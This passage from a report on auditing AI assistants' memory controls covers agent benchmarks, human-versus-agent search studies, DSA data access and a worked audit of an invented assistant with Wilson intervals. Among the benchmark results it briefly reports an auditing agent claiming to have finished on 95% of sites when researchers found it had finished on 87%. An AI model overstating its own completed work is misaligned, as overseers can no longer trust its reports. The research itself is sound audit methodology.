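| The same, plus the role of an auditor | 63.6% | 73.3% | 49.9% |
| The same, plus example cases | 83.5% | 74.0% | 79.9% |
| The same, plus step-by-step reasoning | 86.7% | 74.4% | 88.0% |

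The best result, 86.7%, is less impressive when compared with the 63% or so that an auditor would have got right by marking every case "absent". That baseline follows from the reported scores, which imply that a pattern was present in about 37% of the cases. Many of the example cases also came from the same 100 sites, which may have raised the scores.

On the benchmark, the agent found 91% of the cases where a site added unnecessary steps, but only 40.5% of the cases of hidden information, which included disguised links and text inside collapsed sections. An audit of buried controls depends on detecting hidden information like this. On the other 356 sites, the agent flagged hidden information on 21% of those it completed. If it missed as much there as on the benchmark, the true figure was about 44%.

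Those accuracy figures cover only the sites where the agent finished the task. It reported finishing on 95% of the benchmark sites, but the researchers found that it had finished on 87%. It finished on 79% of the other sites. Crashes and other technical faults caused about 27% of the failures, and security checks such as CAPTCHAs caused 26%. In another 24% of the failures, the agent reached the form but did not reveal all its fields.

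In about 10% of the failures, or roughly nine sites, the agent could not find any way to make a request. Sun and colleagues counted these as failures of the agent because they could not tell whether the site or the agent was at fault. That is fair for scoring an agent, but an auditor looking for buried controls should have a person check those sites first.

The agent cost about $0.52 a site, or under $240 for all 456. Sun and colleagues recommend using such agents to flag problems and having people decide borderline cases. At that price, an auditor could check 28 accounts every month and still afford to have people examine any changes.

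### What an agent's success means

If an agent finds a memory control, that shows a route exists, but not that people would find it, because agents search differently. In *Synthetic Cognitive Walkthrough*, Zhong, McDonald and Hsieh (2025) gave ten people and two AI models the same tasks in a language-learning app and a travel app. The people completed 88.2% of the tasks, while the models completed 100% and 97.2% in fewer steps. The people's attempts exposed ten points where users might fail, and the models' runs exposed three in total. An agent's path is therefore better evidence of the route an expert would take than of how an ordinary user would search.

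The models did much better when the researchers asked them to predict where a person might go wrong on each screen, consistently identifying the points where people had struggled. An auditor could use such predictions to choose which controls to test with participants.

First clicks give a more direct comparison, because the first menu a person opens often decides whether they find a setting. In *What Would GPT Click*, Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026) asked GPT models to reproduce 12 first-click studies with 3,431 human participants. The main model's most popular choice matched the people's in 71% of tasks, but the spread of clicks differed significantly in 53%. On average, people clicked on nine different places per task and the model clicked on about five. Such a model would tend to leave out the wrong menus that only some people try, such as "Privacy" and "Data" in the golf example.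 All three researchers are affiliated with a company that sells user testing, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion that models click differently from people, although other studies support it.

*Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares recordings of agents with recordings of sighted and blind computer users. The standard agent's final goal matched the most common human one in 96.7% of its attempts. But the agents made fewer corrections and often skipped things people did along the way, such as looking for help. An auditor who compared only completion rates would miss these signs of difficulty.

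Agents and people can also fail at the same point for different reasons. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested six agents and 22 people on websites containing 16 kinds of dark pattern. Both groups struggled with harmful default settings and hidden information. People skimmed the page or accepted what seemed normal. Some agents noticed a pre-ticked box but left it ticked because changing it was not part of their task. When a website slipped an extra item into the basket, 70% of the people avoided the trap, but only two of the six agents did.

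Studies disagree about how often AI agents fall for dark patterns. In *SusBench* (2025), people avoided 67.5% of the dark patterns that researchers had added to real websites, and five agents avoided 62–68%. In *DECEPTICON* (2025), dark patterns succeeded against agents more than 70% of the time and against people 31–33% of the time. The two studies used different tasks and agents, so an auditor can't assume that an agent's failure rate on a new settings page will resemble a person's.

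Similar totals can also hide differences on particular designs. In *SusBench*, agents that could read a page's code avoided 93–100% of the pop-up advertisements, compared with 86% for people and 66% for agents that saw only screenshots. The code revealed "close" buttons that were faint on screen. An auditor should give the agent the code to find the expert route, but only screenshots to check what is visible, and should still test visibility with people.

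Testing the conversational route with simulated users needs the same caution. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on customer-service-style tasks. The simulated users gave more information at the start and objected less when something went wrong. A simulated user might therefore ask an assistant to "delete my old job from memory" when a real user would complain about the references to dentistry and give up.

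Gao, Reinecke and colleagues (2026), in *Training Computer Use Agents to Assess the Usability of Graphical User Interfaces*, trained agents on pairs of websites in which one version had deliberate faults. The training made the agents better at identifying which version was harder to use. Such an agent could compare this month's settings page with last month's, but the comparison would not show what share of users would succeed on either page.

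More capable agents will complete more audits, but that alone won't make them behave more like confused newcomers. Human supervision doesn't fully solve the problem either. In Tang and colleagues' study, participants who supervised an agent avoided more dark patterns in 10 of the 16 tasks, but several looked only at what the agent had selected. A human reviewer should therefore examine the page before seeing the agent's route.

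### What only the company can see

An outside auditor has to recruit people and give them a reason to look for a control. The company already has records of people looking. The two kinds of evidence answer different questions:

| Question | Outside audit | Audit with company data |
|---|---|---|
| Which accounts have the control? | Those the auditor tests | All of them |
| What do people call it? | The words and menus that participants try first | The terms users type into the settings search |
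| Where do people give up? | Observed, with reasons, in a small sample | Recorded for everyone who starts, without reasons |
| Do people keep the change? | Only if the auditor follows up with participants | Recorded when users reverse it |
| Does deletion work? | Inferred from the assistant's answers | Checked in the stored records as well |
| How many want a change but never look? | Estimated from interviews and surveys | Not visible in settings records |

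Suppose 10,000 people search an assistant's settings for "forget" in one month, and 6,000 of them get no results. The company has learned that its label doesn't match the words its users use, and adding a search term might fix much of the problem. An outside test with 40 people could suggest the same mismatch but could not show how many users it affects.

Abandoned attempts are harder to interpret. Someone who opens the memory page and leaves may have given up, or may have read the list and found nothing wrong. Reversals are ambiguous too. If 400 people switch memory off and turn it on again within a day, some may have missed the personalisation, and others may have wrongly expected the switch to delete everything. The company would have to ask a sample of them because, as with low usage, the records don't include what people wanted.

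No published audit of an assistant's settings appears to have used such records. European law may provide access to them. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The designation brings independent audits and data access for ChatGPT's search function (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* that OpenAI had until the end of November to comply. It is uncertain whether the audits and data access extend to memory settings, which are not part of search.

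A company could also cooperate voluntarily. The outside auditor could write down the questions before seeing any data, so that the company couldn't choose flattering figures, and the company could return only totals to protect its users' privacy. To check those totals, the auditor could make a known number of searches, abandoned attempts and reversals from test accounts, then ask the company how many it had recorded for those accounts.

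## A worked audit of three memory controls

Tern is an invented AI assistant, and every figure in its audit is invented. Tern has memory on by default. It keeps a list of saved memories and a profile of what it has inferred about the user. An auditor tests three controls: A deletes all saved memories, B corrects the inferred profile, and C switches memory off.

### The tasks and the results

The auditor fixes an endpoint for each control before anybody tries it, and writes a complaint that doesn't name the setting:

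| Control | Complaint | Endpoint in the settings | Endpoint in later answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "It keeps bringing up a bad year. You want everything it has noted about you gone for good." | The list of saved memories is empty | No deleted fact shapes an answer |
| B | "It treats you as a beginner in the kitchen. You trained as a chef." | The profile describes a trained cook | Answers follow the corrected version |
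| C | "Until the summer, you want the answers a stranger would get." | Memory is off | No stored fact shapes an answer |

The expert route for A takes six clicks: Settings, Memory, "Saved memories", a three-dot menu, "Delete all" and a confirmation. B takes three: Settings, "Response tuning" and, after the user types the correction, Save. C also takes three: Settings, Memory and the switch.

Ninety people take part, 30 for each control. Each person tries only one control, so nobody learns a route from an earlier task. They start in a new chat and get no hints. An attempt succeeds if the account's settings reach the endpoint.

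In a separate test of each control's effect, the auditor plants 20 unusual facts in test accounts. After using the control, the auditor waits 48 hours and asks about each fact three times in new chats, the same wait and number of repetitions as in *FORGETMENOT*. A fact counts as returned if it shapes any of the three answers. For B, the auditor plants wrong beliefs, and one counts as returned if Tern goes back to the wrong version. An account that never received the facts produces none of them.

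| | A: delete all | B: correct profile | C: switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks on the expert route | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Users who succeed | 24 of 30 | 4 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Planted facts that return | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 7 of 20 |

A ranks worst on clicks alone. With a limit of four clicks, the auditor would fail A and pass B and C, and would be wrong about all three. A is the only control that most people can reach and that works as promised. B works every time, but hardly anybody finds it. C is the easiest to find, but seven of the 20 facts still affect Tern's answers.

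In the recordings, 15 of the 26 people who did not complete B corrected Tern in the chat, which changes its answers only in that chat. Another eight searched under "Memory", and three did nothing. None of the 26 opened "Response tuning", so shortening the route from three clicks to two would not have helped. Of the six who failed at A, four switched memory off and stopped. Those four would have counted as successes under a looser endpoint, such as "Tern stops using its memories".

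### Calculating the uncertainty

Thirty people are a small sample, so the auditor reports a range with each percentage. A 95% interval comes from a method that, over many repeated tests, would give ranges containing the true rate about 95% of the time. The Wilson interval, a common choice for yes/no results, is:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of people or facts, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For control A, p is 24/30, or 0.8, and n is 30:

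1. z² is 3.84, so z²/2n is 3.84 ÷ 60 = 0.064.
2. p(1 − p)/n is 0.16 ÷ 30 = 0.00533, and z²/4n² is 3.84 ÷ 3,600 = 0.00107. They add up to 0.0064, and the square root is 0.08.
3. Multiplying by z gives 1.96 × 0.08 = 0.157.
4. The divisor, 1 + z²/n, is 1.128.
5. The lower bound is (0.8 + 0.064 − 0.157) ÷ 1.128 = 0.627.
6. The upper bound is (0.8 + 0.064 + 0.157) ÷ 1.128 = 0.905.

The true success rate for A therefore plausibly lies between 62.7% and just under 90.5%. The same formula gives the other ranges:

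| Control | Users who succeed | 95% interval | Facts that return | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 63% to 90% | 0% | 0% to 16% |
| B | 13% | 5% to 30% | 0% | 0% to 16% |
| C | 90% | 74% to 97% | 35% | 18% to 57% |

The simpler formula in many textbooks, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), breaks down on these data. It puts the success rate for C between 79% and 101%. For the facts that return after A, it gives a range from 0% to 0%, as if 20 facts could settle the matter. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show both faults in the results of a real AI test with 20 questions. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, is the basis of the textbook formula.)

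Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, recommend the Wilson interval as one of two good choices for small samples. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) supports this recommendation. With 30 yes/no results, the Wilson interval contained the true value about 96% of the time, compared with about 84% for a standard interval based on the t-distribution.

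Another method, the Clopper-Pearson or "exact" interval, gives A a wider range of 61% to 92%. Bowyer and colleagues consider it too cautious in practice. The choice of method does not change the verdict on A, but it could in a closer case, so the auditor should choose the method before the test.

A perfect score also needs a range. *When 100% Really Isn't 100%*, an article on usability testing, suggests adding one success and one failure to results above 90% to get a better single estimate. B's correction held for all 20 facts, so its adjusted estimate is 21 ÷ 22, or about 95%.

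All these intervals assume that the results are independent. That is reasonable for 30 people working separately, but less so for planted facts. Suppose the auditor had planted the 20 facts in four chats, five in each, and the seven that returned after C had come from only two chats, five from one and two from the other. The usual correction for clustering would raise the standard error, a measure of sampling uncertainty, from about 11 percentage points to about 20. Bowyer and colleagues found that even corrected intervals are unreliable in small samples. The auditor can avoid most of this problem by planting each fact in a separate chat.

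### Applying the rule

Before the test, the auditor wrote down that a control passes if the lower bound for the success rate is above 50% and no planted fact returns. The US standards agency NIST has used a similar approach for voting machines. Its *Usability Performance Benchmarks* describes a controlled test in which every participant gets the same instructions and the machine must reach a minimum score. The minimum is still a choice, since NIST's *Preliminary Report on the Development of a User-Based Conformance Test* states that there are "no natural pass/fail cutoff points".

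With 30 participants, a control meets the first part of the rule if at least 21 succeed. If nine or fewer succeed, the whole range lies below 50% and the auditor can call the control buried. If 10 to 20 succeed, the auditor has to test more people. A and C therefore pass this part, and B is buried.

A control fails the second part if even one fact returns that nobody could have guessed, because that proves the control does not do everything it promises. C fails for this reason, and its interval shows only how common the problem might be. None of A's facts returned, but this is weaker evidence, because as many as 16% of similar facts might still return. To bring that upper bound below 10%, the auditor would need to test at least 35 facts and find that none returned.

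A stricter requirement for success changes only one of the three verdicts:

| Lower bound for success must exceed | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Passes | Fails: buried | Fails: facts return |
| 70% | Undecided | Fails: buried | Fails: facts return |
| 80% | Undecided | Fails: buried | Fails: facts return |

A becomes undecided because its range, 63% to 90%, includes both stricter limits. A larger test could determine whether A passes at the 70% limit. If 80 of 100 people succeeded, the range would be 71% to 87%, and A would pass. With a smaller test, A might not have passed even under the original rule, since eight successes among ten people give a range of 49% to 94%.

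Whether a control passes depends on the wording of the rule as well as the number in it. Exactly 80% of participants succeeded with A, so A would pass a rule that "at least 80% of participants must succeed". If the rule instead required the lower bound to exceed 80%, A would need 29 successes out of 30.

### What each measure could detect

No single measure in the audit covers all five conditions for effective access:

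| Condition | Clicks on the expert route | Users given a complaint | Planted facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user suspects that the control exists | Not tested | Partly tested | Not tested |
| The user finds it | Not tested | Tested | Not tested |
| The user can operate it | Only the number of steps | Tested | Not tested |
| The user can tell that it took effect | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
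| It does take effect | Not tested | Not tested | Tested |
| Error if the auditor used this measure alone | Fails A, passes B and C | Passes C | Passes B |

The test with users only partly covers the first condition, because the complaint already gives people a reason to look.

The auditor needs both the test with users and the planted facts to get all three verdicts right. The click count doesn't change any verdict, but B's short route and very low success rate suggest that the problem is the label or the starting point, and the recordings confirm this.

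Combining the measures into one score would bring back an error. For C, multiplying the 90% of users who succeed by the 65% of facts that stay out of the answers gives 59%. The switch still lets some facts through for everyone who turns memory off, so 59% isn't the share of users who get what they want, even though it looks like a pass.

### What the audit report should state

There is an international standard for reporting usability evaluations, ISO's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), whose outline includes the object of the evaluation, the participants, the tasks, the environment, the data and the criteria set in advance. An auditor of memory controls should also report the effect on later answers. For control A, the main entries could be:

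| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | The complaint, word for word; a new chat as the starting screen; no hints |
| Endpoint | An empty list of saved memories; no planted fact in any answer 48 hours after deletion |
| Version | Tern's phone app, version 8.4, in English, 2 to 13 November 2026, with screenshots of each step |
| Accounts | Free personal accounts in the UK, opened for the test, each with 40 saved memories |
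| Sample | 30 adults who use an AI assistant every week but had never used Tern; 20 planted facts, each in its own chat |
| Rule | Written on 26 October: lower bound of the 95% Wilson interval for success above 50%, and no planted fact returns |
| Result | 24 of 30 succeeded (63% to 90%); 0 of 20 facts returned (0% to 16%); pass |

The version entry should cover the participants' devices as well as the auditor's. Dong and colleagues recorded the expert routes on iOS 26 but report that two of their 11 teenagers used Android phones, so readers can check whether a difference between phones might explain a longer route. Dates matter because a company may withdraw a feature. *FORGETMENOT* left out Meta AI and Perplexity because both dropped long-term memory during the study.

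The report should also say who judged the attempts. In Dong and colleagues' study, two researchers scored 27 of the 88 attempts and resolved every disagreement before one researcher scored the rest. Tern's auditor could have a second person check the accounts without knowing which control each participant was supposed to use.

Finally, the report should list the conditions that nobody tested. For control A, these include:

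- Confirmation: the auditor did not ask participants whether they believed the deletion had worked.
- Other accounts: the auditor did not test paid accounts, employers' accounts or the website.
- Longer delays: a fact that was absent after 48 hours might return after a month.
- Other questions: in *FORGETMENOT*, with memory fully on, Replika never gave an invented user's legal name when asked directly. It did so in 75% of its answers to prompts that pressed for a quick reply.
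- Actions outside the chat: in the same study, also with memory on, Gemini put 59 of 83 personal details into emails to another person at least once. Tern's auditor tested only answers in a chat.
- Erasure: the auditor can report that no planted fact shaped an answer, but not that Tern's maker erased the facts.
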